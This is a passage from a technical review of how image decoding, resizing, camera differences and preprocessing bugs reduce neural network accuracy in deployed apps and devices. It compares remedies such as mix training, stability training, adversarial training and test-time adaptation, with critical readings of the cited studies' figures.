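MVP beats Lens by about 3 points on both datasets. Most of that gain remains when the software picks one photo by its score $S_i$, crops it 320 ways and takes a vote over the crops. The four extra photos add about 1 point on the screen and 0.6 on prints, so different exposures contribute less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. Voting over all 27 photos without selecting among them does nearly as well.

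The selection step is also sensitive to design choices. Accuracy on prints falls to 18% when the formula uses all 12 layers instead of the first three. Im and colleagues compared such choices on the same two datasets they used for their main results, so some of the small differences may come from tuning. MVP's lead over the best combination with Lens on prints shrinks to 0.2 points when CLIP's ResNet-50 replaces its transformer.

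For now, the method suits cameras pointed at still scenes. Im and colleagues suggest it for security monitoring, inspection and computer-assisted surgery, but in any of these, voting over several exposures would have problems if something moved between shots.

### Restoring contrast inside the device

A cheap sensor may not offer useful settings, but software or hardware can still correct its images before they reach the network. Mali (2026), in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference*, built a zebra-crossing detector that needs no ordinary processor. A low-cost camera sends frames to a programmable chip, which reduces each one to 80 by 60 grey pixels and runs a small CNN whose weights are all +1 or −1.

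The camera's pictures use only a narrow band of grey levels, while the training photos used the full range. This is a serious problem for such a network because its first layer adds and subtracts pixel values and compares the result with a fixed threshold. When the difference between a white stripe and the road shrinks, the result may no longer reach that threshold.

The chip therefore stretches the contrast of every frame. It finds the 25th darkest and the 25th brightest of the 4,800 pixels and spreads the values between them over the full range from 0 to 255. Ignoring the most extreme pixels keeps a single lamp from distorting the calculation. If the two values are 90 and 190, the chip multiplies differences in brightness by 2.55. If they are 100 and 150, a full stretch would need a factor of 5.1, but Mali capped the factor at 2.7 so that faint texture on a blank surface wouldn't turn into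 stripes.

On 524 dashcam frames, the network's accuracy fell from 79.4% at full contrast to 47.7% when Mali reduced the contrast to that of the camera. A program that always answered "crossing" would have scored 56%, the share of frames that show one. The contrast stage brought the network's accuracy back to 78.2%. On 115 street photos, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 67.0% and recovered to 78.3%. Over nine simulated camera effects, including blur, noise and changes in brightness, the stage raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 76.9%.

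Mali measured the two full-contrast scores on the chip. The other figures come from a software copy of the detector, which he ran on artificially degraded pictures. The chip matched the software on all 639 undegraded test images, so the copy is trustworthy. There is good evidence that the stage restores accuracy lost to low contrast, which a multiplication can undo. But Mali's tests with the live camera were only qualitative, so they did not measure how much accuracy the stage restores on the camera's own pictures, which have noise and blur as well as low contrast.

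## Evidence from deployed applications and model audits

In the experiments so far, researchers changed one part of a working pipeline. A deployed app may already have a fault in its pipeline, and the developer may never notice it. Common mistakes in preparing the image can lower accuracy by 20 points or more, much more than most swaps between correct libraries. Nobody knows how many apps contain such mistakes, because most of the mistakes produce no error message.

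### What developers report

For *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021) collected posts about TensorFlow Lite or Core ML, the main tools for running networks on Android phones and iPhones. The posts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and issue reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers read them and kept 287 (117 from Stack Overflow and 170 from GitHub), which described 304 faults.

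| Stage | Faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the model to the phone's format | 147 | 48.4% |
| Building it into the app | 38 | 12.5% |
| Preparing the input data | 7 | 2.3% |
| Running the model | 110 | 36.2% |
| Updating the model on the phone | 2 | 0.7% |

Conversion faults are the most common, but most of them stop the conversion with an error message, so they delay an app but can't make a finished one less accurate. In about a third of conversion faults, the phone's tool didn't support an operation in the network. Only six concerned the settings for quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits.

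The 2.3% for preparing data is misleadingly low. This category covers apps that fail to access or process a user's picture or text. Chen and colleagues point out that developers usually ask about such problems without mentioning a network, so the search would have missed most of them. Wrong preprocessing usually shows up only when the model runs and gives strange answers. Of the 110 faults at that stage, developers fixed 26 (8.6% of all the faults) by correcting how the app prepared the input or interpreted the output, though some of the 26 concerned only the output.

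The cause can be hard to find even when a developer notices the problem. One developer got worse predictions after converting and quantising a model. Quantisation normally loses some accuracy, so she couldn't easily tell whether anything was wrong. The cause was a faulty conversion function in one version of TensorFlow, and upgrading to the next version fixed it.

### Why nobody knows how common these faults are

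About 61 of the 304 faults caused no error or crash, and in 39 of these the app gave unexpected results. Silent faults probably make up a much larger share of the faults in released apps. Suppose 1,000 apps have a fault that causes a crash and another 1,000 have a silent one. If developers post about one in ten crashes but only one in a hundred silent faults, a survey of posts will find 100 crashes and 10 silent faults, so silent faults will seem to make up 9% of the total instead of half. Developers also have to fix most crashes before release, whereas a silent fault can reach users.

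The way Chen and colleagues chose posts probably widened this gap. They kept only Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer, and removed GitHub issues that were still open or had no reply, so that every fault had a confirmed solution. This excluded faults that nobody could explain. They also left out bugs in TensorFlow Lite and Core ML themselves, which can affect many apps at once.

The survey is good evidence that certain faults exist and of how developers fix them, but its percentages are shares of requests for help. Even a complete list of posts wouldn't show how often deployed apps have faults, because nobody counted the apps that developers deployed without trouble. The data also end in June 2020, and both tools have changed since then.

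### What common mistakes cost

Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXRAY*, measured the damage typical mistakes cause by introducing them on purpose. They chose the mistakes after talking to engineers who put networks into products. They ran image classifiers, including three versions of MobileNet, on Pixel phones and fed them ImageNet pictures from storage instead of the camera. Each test introduced only one mistake.

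Dakkak and colleagues encountered the problem in 2018 while trying to reproduce the published accuracies of shared models. They tested six networks with correct preprocessing and again with one step wrong. The table shows by how many percentage points each mistake reduced top-1 accuracy in the two studies.

| Mistake | Qiu and colleagues | Dakkak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of type conversion | not tested | 0.02 at most |
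| No central crop | not tested | 0.1–2.0 |
| Different resizing function | 1–3 | not tested |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19 | 11–14 |
| Wrong value scale | up to 20 | not tested |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39 | not tested |

The two studies agree fairly well on swapped colours, the only mistake that both tested.

Like swapped colours, a wrong value scale is easy to miss, because the software accepts it without reporting an error. Many networks expect values from −1 (black) to 1 (white). If the app supplies values from 0 to 1 instead, white is still 1, but black becomes 0, which is mid-grey on the network's scale. The network then receives a washed-out picture with half the contrast.

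Rotation hurts performance the most, even though Qiu and colleagues say that most of these networks were trained with random changes such as rotation and flipping. A photo can easily end up rotated on a phone, for example when a decoder ignores its orientation tag.

Dakkak and colleagues showed that preprocessing mistakes could explain a failed reproduction, but not that such mistakes had caused any particular failure. With correct preprocessing, all six networks came within 0.4 points of their published accuracy. In the text, they mention gaps of up to 5.5 points, presumably for models outside the table, and note that the cause is hard to find when a model's documentation is incomplete. They also report that omitting the crop lowers accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 points, which doesn't match the table either. They republished the table in 2020 with the same figures, so the two papers count as one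 experiment.

Their evidence on decoding and type conversion is weaker. They compared the pixels that two decoders produced but not the resulting accuracies. One of their formulas for type conversion would shrink the inputs 255-fold, but accuracy hardly changed, so the code they tested almost certainly didn't do that.

### Finding a fault by comparing logs

ML-EXray is also a tool for finding such mistakes. It works in four steps:

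1. The app records the prepared picture and, if needed, the output of every layer in the network.
2. A reference pipeline, which prepares pictures as in training, processes the same data and records the same values.
3. The tool compares the accuracy of the two pipelines.
4. If the app is less accurate, the tool compares the logs to find where they start to differ.

For each layer, the tool divides the root-mean-square difference between the two logs (rMSE) by the range of the layer's output values $e_i$:

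$$\widehat{\mathrm{rMSE}} = \frac{\mathrm{rMSE}}{\max_i e_i - \min_i e_i}$$

If a layer's values run from 0 to 5 and the logs differ by 0.5, the difference is 10% of the range. A large difference in the prepared picture suggests a fault in preprocessing, and a sudden jump at one layer suggests a fault in that layer. Short tests can then check for particular mistakes. For example, to test for swapped colours, the tool swaps red and blue in the app's picture and checks whether it now matches the reference.

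This method found two faults that Qiu and colleagues say nobody had reported before. TensorFlow Lite has a fast version of each operation for products and a slow, simple version for debugging. The accuracy of an 8-bit MobileNetV2 fell to 0% with the fast version, but the network worked almost normally with the slow one. With the fast version, the logs first diverged at the second layer, a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately. An 8-bit MobileNetV3 scored 0% with both versions, and its errors peaked at the average-pooling layers. The team reported both faults to TensorFlow's developers.

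Rounding to 8 bits lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy by only 0.77 points in *SysNoise*, so rounding alone can't explain a collapse like this. Two systems described as running the same 8-bit network may therefore differ because one of them is broken. Both faults were bugs in the framework, so Chen and colleagues would have excluded them from their survey.

The main difficulty with this method is getting a correct reference pipeline. App developers often don't know how the network's makers preprocessed their images. If the same developer writes both the app and the reference pipeline, both may contain the same mistake, and the logs will match despite it. ML-EXray includes reference pipelines for some widely used models, but a company's own network needs a separate one.

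Qiu and colleagues also describe such problems at two unnamed companies. Popular vision models lost a lot of accuracy when a search company deployed them, and a social media company found that some quantised networks failed on particular chips. These accounts are evidence that serious faults occur in large companies' products, but they include too little detail to check.

### Are bugs system noise?

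Swapped colour channels count as system noise in both the broad and the narrow sense. But an app that passes blue values to a network's red input has a bug, unlike an app that uses OpenCV instead of Pillow, since both libraries decode JPEGs correctly. Correcting the channel order restores all the accuracy lost to the swap.

Resizing mismatches are harder to label as either bugs or noise. Qiu and colleagues count bilinear resizing in place of area averaging as a bug, while *SysNoise* counts similar swaps as noise. Both resizing methods work as designed, and accuracy drops because the app uses a different one from the training pipeline. The developer may never have known which method was used in training.

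Treating bugs as a separate cause of accuracy loss is more useful, because fixing a bug is usually easier than making a network tolerate many correct decoders. The size of the loss is a first clue to its cause. In *SysNoise*, all the software changes together never lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points, so an engineer who sees a 15-point drop should look for a bug before suspecting the decoder. A 2-point drop could come from a bug or a software change, since mistakenly leaving out the crop lowers accuracy about as much as changing the resizer.

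### Vision-language models and a one-pixel resize

The apps in these studies mostly give a network pictures of one fixed size. Many vision-language models instead divide a picture into tiles or a grid of small patches, whose number depends on the picture's size. They turn these into "visual tokens", the units that the language part of the model processes. The number of tiles or patches changes in steps, so making a picture one pixel taller can change the layout.

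Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, tested whether these sudden changes affect the answers. For each question, they made two pairs of pictures, and the pictures in each pair differed by one pixel in height or width. That pixel changed the layout in one pair but not in the other, a nearby control. They measured the instability within each pair.

Across seven models and four sets of questions, instability was 5.59 points higher on average when the layout changed. It was higher in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, and in 19 of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Without the two InternVL models, which had only 22 to 95 questions per set, the average increase is about 4.9 points, so the result doesn't depend on the small samples.

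Resizing a picture also changes its pixels slightly. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues tested four of the models, first changing only the layout and then only the picture. Changing the layout caused 3.6 to 7.9 points more instability. A resized picture can therefore lead to a different answer even when its pixels have barely changed.

When the researchers told the model where to look, it correctly read the same image tiles in 178 of the 300 errors they examined (59%), so most of these errors weren't caused by lost detail. In one example, a one-pixel change reduced the number of tiles from four to two, and the model answered "1" instead of "24". It read "24" correctly from the same two tiles once it was told where to look.

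A deployed app could plausibly cross such a boundary by accident. For example, two resizing programs might round a height of 447.5 pixels in different directions. But Lin and colleagues deliberately chose sizes on either side of a boundary, and most pictures aren't that close to one, so the 5.59 points don't measure the instability users would see.

### Larger changes in scale and padding

In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) made larger changes to pictures without removing any content. They tested ten models on 1,000 questions about pictures that they enlarged by factors of 1.5 to 6 or placed on a larger white canvas. Extending the canvas in both directions lowered accuracy by at most 10%. Extending it in only one direction, which turns the picture into a long strip, lowered accuracy by 5 to 18%, although it adds less white space. They conclude that unusual proportions, which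 disrupt how the models process position, reduce accuracy more than extra blank space does.

The models also differed in which change hurt them. Of the questions it had answered correctly with the original pictures, Pixtral-12B still got an average of 89% right when the pictures were enlarged, but only about 51% when they were padded in one direction. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the corresponding figures were 68% with enlargement and about 84% with padding. A model that handles one kind of preprocessing well may therefore handle another badly, much as *SysNoise* found for classifiers.

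Schild and de Melo also report that Llama-3.2-11B got about half of the questions wrong with the original pictures, but answered 77% of those correctly under at least one alteration. This result is too weak to support their inference that only a small share of errors come from weak reasoning, because repeated attempts give a model more chances to be right by luck. Someone guessing at random on questions with four options would get at least one of five independent attempts right 76% of the time. On average, a single alteration seems to have corrected only about 17% of Llama's errors.

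Preprocessing can also remove all the evidence a model needs to answer correctly. *Certified Interface Aliases* examined 20 resizing configurations for vision-language models. In 17 of them, its method could produce two pictures with opposite correct answers that become exactly the same input. In each of the 18 pairs tested, models gave both pictures exactly the same score. A model cannot tell such pictures apart, so its average accuracy on the pair is 50%, however long it reasons. If a share $\kappa$ of the pairs in a test were of this kind, no model could score above $1 - \kappa/2$, or 95% when $\kappa$ is 10%.

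The researchers built these pairs on purpose, so finding them for 17 configurations doesn't show that exact matches occur among ordinary photos. The other three configurations aren't necessarily safe, because a different method might produce matching pairs for them.

### A hospital model on a cheaper ultrasound probe

A preprocessing mistake can also make a new device look much worse than it is. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) trained a small CNN to outline the fetal head in ultrasound images from hospital machines. Software then fitted an ellipse to the outline and calculated head circumference. The system's average error was 2.34 mm on images from the same hospital dataset, HC18. The researchers then used it, without retraining, on images from a handheld probe that costs about $1,350.

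The network expects pictures that are 1.5 times as wide as they are tall, but the probe's images are taller than they are wide. Gao and colleagues tried different ways of making them fit and compared the results with hospital measurements from the same day:

| Preparation | Average error (mm) |
|---|---|
| Stretch the image to fit | 49.45 |
| Keep its proportions and pad the edges | 17.06 |
| Pad, find the head, then crop around it and repeat | 16.12 |

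Stretching the images squashed the head more than twofold along one axis and tripled the error. The software undid the squashing before measuring the head, so the extra error came from the network outlining squashed heads badly, not from measuring a squashed outline. Keeping the images' proportions removed nearly all of the extra error.

The paper's abstract attributes about a third of the gap to preprocessing, but its figures suggest 71%. Stretching the images raised the error to 47.1 mm above the HC18 result, and better preparation removed 33.3 mm of that. The network's average error was 10.48 mm when compared with a person's tracing of the same handheld image, so differences between the hospital and handheld measurements probably account for part of the remaining 16.12 mm error.

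The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison covers only 18 patients from one clinic, all scanned with one type of probe. Gao and colleagues left out ten other patients whose hospital record differed by more than 10% from a tracing of the handheld image. The network measures a length, so its errors in millimetres can't be converted into a classifier's accuracy loss. But all the methods used the same images and trained networks, so the large difference between stretching and padding must come from how the images were prepared.

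Testing on the hospital dataset couldn't have revealed the problem. Its images already had the same proportions as the network's input, so stretching and padding produced identical images.

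## Trials of remedies

Engineers can either remove the difference between two pipelines or train a network to tolerate it. Removing the difference works best, but some hardware makes this impossible, and shared software can't remove a sensor's randomness. Two training methods designed for this problem, mix training and stability training, gave clear gains in small tests. Defences borrowed from work on attacks and natural corruptions gave mixed results and sometimes made networks less steady.

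### Matching the pipelines

If a device runs the same versions of the decoder and resizer as the training system, with the same settings, the network receives practically the same pixel values on both, and the accuracy loss from those two steps disappears.

A team can also match the pipelines by training with the device's software. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with different resizers. When the device resizes with OpenCV nearest, the network trained with Pillow bilinear scores 72.1%, while the one trained with OpenCV nearest scores 76.1%. When each network is tested with its own resizer, the two trained on nearest-neighbour pictures score 76.0% and 76.1%, close to the Pillow bilinear network's 76.6%, so nearest-neighbour resizing does little harm to a network that learned from such pictures. However, every kind of device needs its own training run, which may suit a company with one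 product but not an app that has to run on thousands of phone models.

Hardware can rule out the first approach, because a decoding circuit may output only YUV or a chip's pooling layers may always round up. *SysNoise* adds that many hardware vendors supply the final steps of object detection as closed routines, whose results often differ from those of the training system. An engineer can sometimes bypass a decoding circuit by decoding on the main processor, though this is slower. The pooling rule is easier to match by changing the training software, which can also round up.

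Some developers build image preprocessing into the network to try to keep it the same in training and deployment. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a plant disease classifier, builds in random rotations, zooms, shifts and contrast changes, and claims that the trained and deployed models therefore share one definition of preprocessing. But these random changes are switched off after training, so they were never a source of mismatch. The paper doesn't describe decoding or resizing as part of the network, and a different decoder or resizer could still change the network's input.

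### One converter for raw photos

App developers usually can't replace a phone's ISP, but on some phones they can bypass at least part of it. Cidon and colleagues took raw photos with the Samsung phone and the iPhone and converted them all to PNG with ImageMagick. This replaced the two phones' ISPs with a single program and avoided lossy compression.

Instability between the two phones fell by an average of 11.5%, and fell for all five kinds of object. This is a relative reduction, so an instability of 15% would become about 13.3%. Accuracy hardly changed. Only two of the team's five phones could save raw files, and the files are large. In the team's test of file formats, PNGs averaged 6.5 megabytes and JPEGs 1.5 megabytes.

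### Mix training

When a team doesn't know which software a device will use, it can train the network on several versions. Wang and colleagues call this mix training:

1. The team lists the decoders or resizers that the network may meet.
2. At each training step, the software picks one of them at random.
3. It prepares the images with that choice and updates the weights as usual.

The table gives top-1 accuracies, in per cent, for ResNet-50. It compares mix training over six resizers with training on Pillow bilinear alone and with training on whichever resizer the test uses.

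| Tested with | Trained on Pillow bilinear | Trained on the test's resizer | Mix training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.2 |
| Pillow nearest | 72.2 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.5 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenCV nearest | 72.1 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 74.1 | 74.8 | 76.3 |

Mix training reduces the standard deviation across the six resizers from 2.02 points to 0.27, compared with 0.46 for the steadiest network trained on a single resizer, Pillow nearest. For five of the resizers, the mixed network comes within 0.1 to 0.4 points of the specialised one, so training one mixed network can substitute for training a network per device. For OpenCV bicubic, it beats the specialised network by 1.5 points. That specialised network is an odd case, because it scores within 0.2 points of the network trained on Pillow bicubic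 in all six tests. With Pillow bilinear, mix training lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, although Wang and colleagues say that it doesn't hurt accuracy on the original pipeline. A difference that small could be chance with one training run per method.

Training on one well-chosen resizer gives most of the benefit of training on a mix. Averaged over the six tests, the network trained on Pillow bilinear scores 74.5%, the one trained on OpenCV bilinear 76.0% and the mixed one 76.2%. The mixed network's advantage over the OpenCV one is larger in the worst case, at 75.8% to 75.2%.

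The test used the same six resizers as the training, so it can't show whether a network trained on a mix of resizers would also work with one not used in training, such as a resizer built into a new chip. An easy check would be to leave one resizer out of the training and test the network on it.

The evidence for mixing decoders is weaker. Mix training over Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg gave a standard deviation of 0.07 points, compared with 0.36 for the best single decoder. But nearly all of the variation came from the doubtful FFmpeg figures that appear in both the 2021 paper and *SysNoise*. If the three decoders are practically interchangeable, mix training had almost nothing to fix. The mix didn't include DALI, which does give different results. Neither paper reports a network trained on mixed decoders and mixed resizers together, although the algorithm allows it.

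### Stability training

Mix training shows the network different versions of its images but doesn't ask it to treat two versions of one image alike. Stability training does. Zheng and colleagues devised it in 2016 for noisy images, and Cidon and colleagues adapted it to differences between phones. For each training photo $x$, the software also takes a second version $x'$ and minimises

$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\,L_s(x, x')$$

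Here $L_0$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, $L_s$ is a penalty for treating the two versions differently, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The team tried two forms of $L_s$. One is the distance between the two versions' embeddings, taken just before the network's last layer:

$$L_s = \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_2$$

The other is the relative entropy, which compares the probabilities that the network gives each class:

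$$L_s = \sum_j P(y_j \mid x)\,\log\frac{P(y_j \mid x)}{P(y_j \mid x')}$$

Suppose the network gives "water bottle" a probability of 0.6 and "bubble" 0.4 on the first version, and the reverse on the second. The relative entropy is then $0.6\ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx 0.08$. It would be zero if the probabilities were the same for both versions.

The team fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained MobileNetV2 on Samsung photos from the five-phone experiment. They obtained the second version in four ways, and also fine-tuned the model without a second version. The table gives the percentage instability between Samsung and iPhone photos after fine-tuning.

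| Second version of the photo | Embedding distance | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone photo of the same picture | 3.91 | 6.32 |
| One of ten iPhone photos of the same class | 4.22 | 5.72 |
| Random changes of colour, contrast, brightness and JPEG quality | 5.12 | 4.52 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.12 | 4.82 |
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 7.22 | 6.62 |

Every version of stability training gives lower instability than plain fine-tuning, and accuracy also rises slightly. Paired photos with the embedding distance work best, but they require photographing every training picture with both phones. Ten photos per class work almost as well. That is 50 photos per new phone for the team's five classes, but it would be 10,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A developer who can't collect any photos can use the random changes with relative entropy, which gave an instability of 4.52%.

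The small differences in the table mean little. All ten figures are very close to multiples of 0.301 percentage points, which suggests that the test set had about 332 pictures. If so, paired photos left 13 unstable pictures, ten photos per class left 14, and plain fine-tuning left 24 or 22, depending on the version of the network.

Cidon and colleagues say that their fine-tuning reduces instability by about 75%, but they don't state the baseline. Their best result was 3.91%, so a 75% reduction implies a starting point of about 15.6%, which is within the 14 to 17% they measured before any fine-tuning. The baseline therefore seems to be the untuned network. If so, plain fine-tuning alone lowered instability from about 15.6% to 7.2%, nearly three-quarters of the whole improvement. Compared with plain fine-tuning, stability training reduced instability by 46% with paired photos and by 42% with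 ten photos per class. The 75% figure may be too high, because the 14 to 17% came from five phones and the later test compared only two.

Part of the 46% reduction may come from the extra photos rather than the new penalty. The plain version was trained only on Samsung photos, while the paired version was also trained on iPhone photos, and the test included both phones. A fairer comparison would have added the iPhone photos to plain fine-tuning. The versions with random changes and Gaussian noise used no iPhone photos, so they avoid this problem. With relative entropy, they lowered instability by 32% and 27%, so the penalty does seem to help with a phone whose photos were not used in training. It has not been tested on a third phone, or on real objects instead of pictures on a screen.

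### Showing three answers

An app can also offer several of the network's highest-scoring classes instead of one. When Cidon and colleagues counted a photo as correct if the right class was among the top three, accuracy rose and instability fell, each by about 30%. This needs no training or new photos, but it only suits apps such as visual search, where people can pick from a short list, and not systems that need a single label, such as a camera that sorts bottles automatically.

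The new rule doesn't guarantee a gain in stability, because a picture that counted as stable becomes unstable if the right class ranks third on one phone and fourth on the other. In the experiment, such cases must have been rarer than pictures that became right on both phones.

### Data augmentation

Many training methods make networks more robust to natural corruptions, usually by altering the training images, but their effect on system noise varies. Tang and colleagues found that Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, made networks steadier across decoders and resizers. They also found that AugMix, which blends several altered copies of one image, made networks less steady, although it improved results on ImageNet-C.

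*SysNoise* tested AugMix and four other augmentation schemes on ResNet-50. None reduced the accuracy loss for all five kinds of system noise tested. They tended to help when the decoder or the pooling size changed, but not when the resizer or the numerical precision did. This is compatible with the AugMix result, because resizing accounts for most of the variation that Tang and colleagues measured. Both papers show these results only in charts, so it is hard to tell how large the effects are.

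Training on compressed images as a defence against compression can lower accuracy on some tasks. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) compressed each training image at a random JPEG quality, trying three different ranges, and found that this generally lowered accuracy on fine-grained tasks, in which the classes look much alike. Such tasks often depend on fine texture, which compression removes. The comparison measured only ordinary accuracy, so the networks may still have learned to handle compression better.

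### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks. At each step, the software computes small changes to the training images that make the network misclassify them, then trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. This takes much more computation than ordinary training.

For CNNs, the results conflict. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained against attacks of different strengths. With stronger attacks, accuracy usually varied less between resizers, but mostly because it was lower with all of them. Very mild adversarial training raised accuracy with the worst resizer from 70.6% to 71.7%, while accuracy with Pillow bilinear fell only from 75.6% to 75.2%. With stronger attacks, the worst-case accuracy started to fall again.

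In the same paper, adversarial training reduced the spread from 2.27 points for the standard network to 0.42, but lowered accuracy with Pillow bilinear by 22.5 points. The paper cites smaller changes when it argues for mix training, a fall in spread from 1.07 to 0.42 points and a loss of 19.2 points of accuracy, because its baseline there is a network that had already been through mild adversarial training. Mix training is still far better when the standard network is the baseline.

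In *SysNoise*, by contrast, adversarial training increased the accuracy loss of two CNNs for 80% of the noise types, especially decoders and resizers. Tang and colleagues also found that it made CNNs less steady. The results may conflict because the standard network in the 2021 test had trained with Pillow bilinear, which left it unusually sensitive to other resizers and gave it much room to improve. The 2021 paper's other ResNet-50, apparently trained with DALI, had a spread of only 0.55 without adversarial training.

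Tang and colleagues report a clear benefit for vision transformers. They trained ViT-B/16 on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, first with the recipe used for all the architectures in their benchmark and then with the recipe designed for transformers.

| Recipe | Adversarial training | Accuracy (%) | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | No | 66.7 | −0.652 |
| Shared | Yes | 70.0 | −0.385 |
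| For transformers | No | 75.1 | −0.409 |
| For transformers | Yes | 74.7 | −0.378 |

With the shared recipe, adversarial training reduces the spread by 41% and raises accuracy. With the better recipe, it reduces the spread by only 8% and slightly lowers accuracy. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from making up for a poor recipe, since the better recipe alone gives nearly as small a spread. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the attacks used with the shared recipe were 32 times as strong. Stronger attacks might also have helped more under the better recipe, or they might have harmed accuracy. When the team used the better recipe to train on attacked images alone, the network failed to learn.

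### Adapting the network during use

Test-time adaptation changes the network after deployment, using the pictures it receives. TENT, a common method, needs no labels. It adjusts the network to make its predictions more certain, by reducing the entropy

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.33. The method helps on ImageNet-C, but nothing in the formula checks that the prediction is right.

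*SysNoise* applied TENT to ten networks. The table gives the average accuracy loss without and with TENT, in percentage points.

| Network | Decoder | Resizing | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 → 4.81 | 0.75 → 4.67 | 0.09 → 3.78 |
| MCUNet | 0.41 → 5.03 | 4.02 → 4.76 | 0.20 → 0.95 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.18 → 7.32 | 0.42 → 3.68 | 1.21 → 2.28 |
| ViT-Tiny | 1.04 → 1.38 | 0.99 → 1.16 | 0.46 → 0.28 |

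These losses are very large for most networks, but the paper leaves out a necessary control. It measures every loss from the network's original accuracy and doesn't report how TENT affects accuracy on unchanged images. ResNet-50 loses almost nothing to colour conversion without TENT, so TENT itself probably causes most of the 3.78-point loss seen with it. Subtracting that effect leaves a decoder loss of about 1.1 points, close to the original 0.98. The same reasoning doesn't account for MCUNet's results, because its decoder loss grows far more than its colour loss.

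*SysNoise* suggests that the changes it tests are too small for adaptation to be worthwhile. One result that the paper doesn't discuss supports this. TENT did help against the largest single loss among the classifiers, cutting MCUNet's loss with its worst resizer from 9.31 points to 6.22. Whether or not this explanation is right, TENT is a poor choice for a mismatch that lowers accuracy by only a point or two.

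### Fine-tuning CLIP against JPEG

Stability training needs labels, which the makers of a general-purpose encoder may not have for their images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* replaces the labels with the original encoder. If $f$ is the original encoder, $f'$ the tuned one and $x_k$ the image $x$ saved at a random JPEG quality $k$, the method minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\cos\big(f'(x), f'(x_k)\big) + \lambda\cos\big(f(x), f'(x)\big)\Big]$$

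over a set of images $D$. The first term rewards similar embeddings for the original and compressed versions. The second keeps the tuned encoder close to the old one, so that classifiers built on it still work. The researchers tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 for 50 epochs on 20,000 ImageNet pictures, with qualities from 30 to 70.

| $\lambda$ | Average radius | Accuracy on uncompressed images (%) |
|---|---|---|
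| Before tuning | 0.084 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 68.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the embeddings move about 30% less under compression, and accuracy drops by 0.4 points. With $\lambda = 0$, the encoder learns to give nearly every picture the same embedding, so the embeddings barely change under compression but classification is no better than chance.

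The paper doesn't give the tuned encoder's accuracy on compressed images, which is what a user would care about. Before tuning, compression lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. If that loss shrank in proportion to the radius, it would now be about 2.4 points, and accuracy on compressed images would rise from 65.1% to about 65.6%. By this rough guess, a much steadier embedding may bring a small gain in accuracy.

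### Training for 8-bit arithmetic

Quantisation-aware training prepares a network for INT8 by rounding weights and intermediate values during training as the chip will, so the network learns weights that still work after rounding. *SysNoise* cites a 2018 paper by Jacob and colleagues on this approach but tests only conversion without it.

Converting to INT8 lowers the accuracy of the 26 classifiers by a median of 0.4 points and at most 1.12 points, for ViT-Base, which limits how much such training could recover. ResNet-50 loses only 0.06 points, so extra training for INT8 alone would hardly be worth the effort. It might be more useful when other parts of the pipeline change too, since INT8 then lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.09 points. Training can't repair a faulty 8-bit routine like the one that reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy to 0%. Engineers have to find such faults by comparing logs.

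### Gains and costs

The gains in the table below come from different networks and measures, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The table omits one remedy, setting the camera's exposure to suit the network, which helps mainly when automatic exposure does badly.

| Remedy | Noise addressed | Measured gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the device's resizer | Resizing mismatch | Up to 4.0 points of accuracy | One training run per kind of device |
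| One converter for raw photos | ISP and compression | Instability down 11.5% | Few phones allow it; large files |
| Mix training | Resizing mismatch | Spread down from 2.02 to 0.27 points | About 0.4 points on the original pipeline; untested on new resizers |
| Stability training, paired photos | Differences between phones | Instability down from 7.22% to 3.91% | Every training picture photographed with both phones |
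| Stability training, ten photos per class | Differences between phones | Instability down from 7.22% to 4.22% | New photos for every phone |
| Stability training, random changes | Differences between phones | Instability down from 6.62% to 4.52% | Extra training, but no new photos |
| Showing three answers | All kinds | Instability down about 30% | The user has to choose |
| Mixup | Decoder and resizer | Steadier; size shown only in a chart | Changes to the training recipe |
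| Adversarial training of ViT-B/16 | Decoder and resizer | Spread down 41%, or 8% with the better recipe | Much more computation |
| TENT | Decoder, resizer and colour | Mostly negative | Several points of accuracy for many networks |
| Fine-tuning CLIP | JPEG compression | Embeddings move about 30% less | 0.4 points on uncompressed images |
| Quantisation-aware training | INT8 rounding | Not tested in *SysNoise*; at most 1.12 points to recover from INT8 alone | Extra training |
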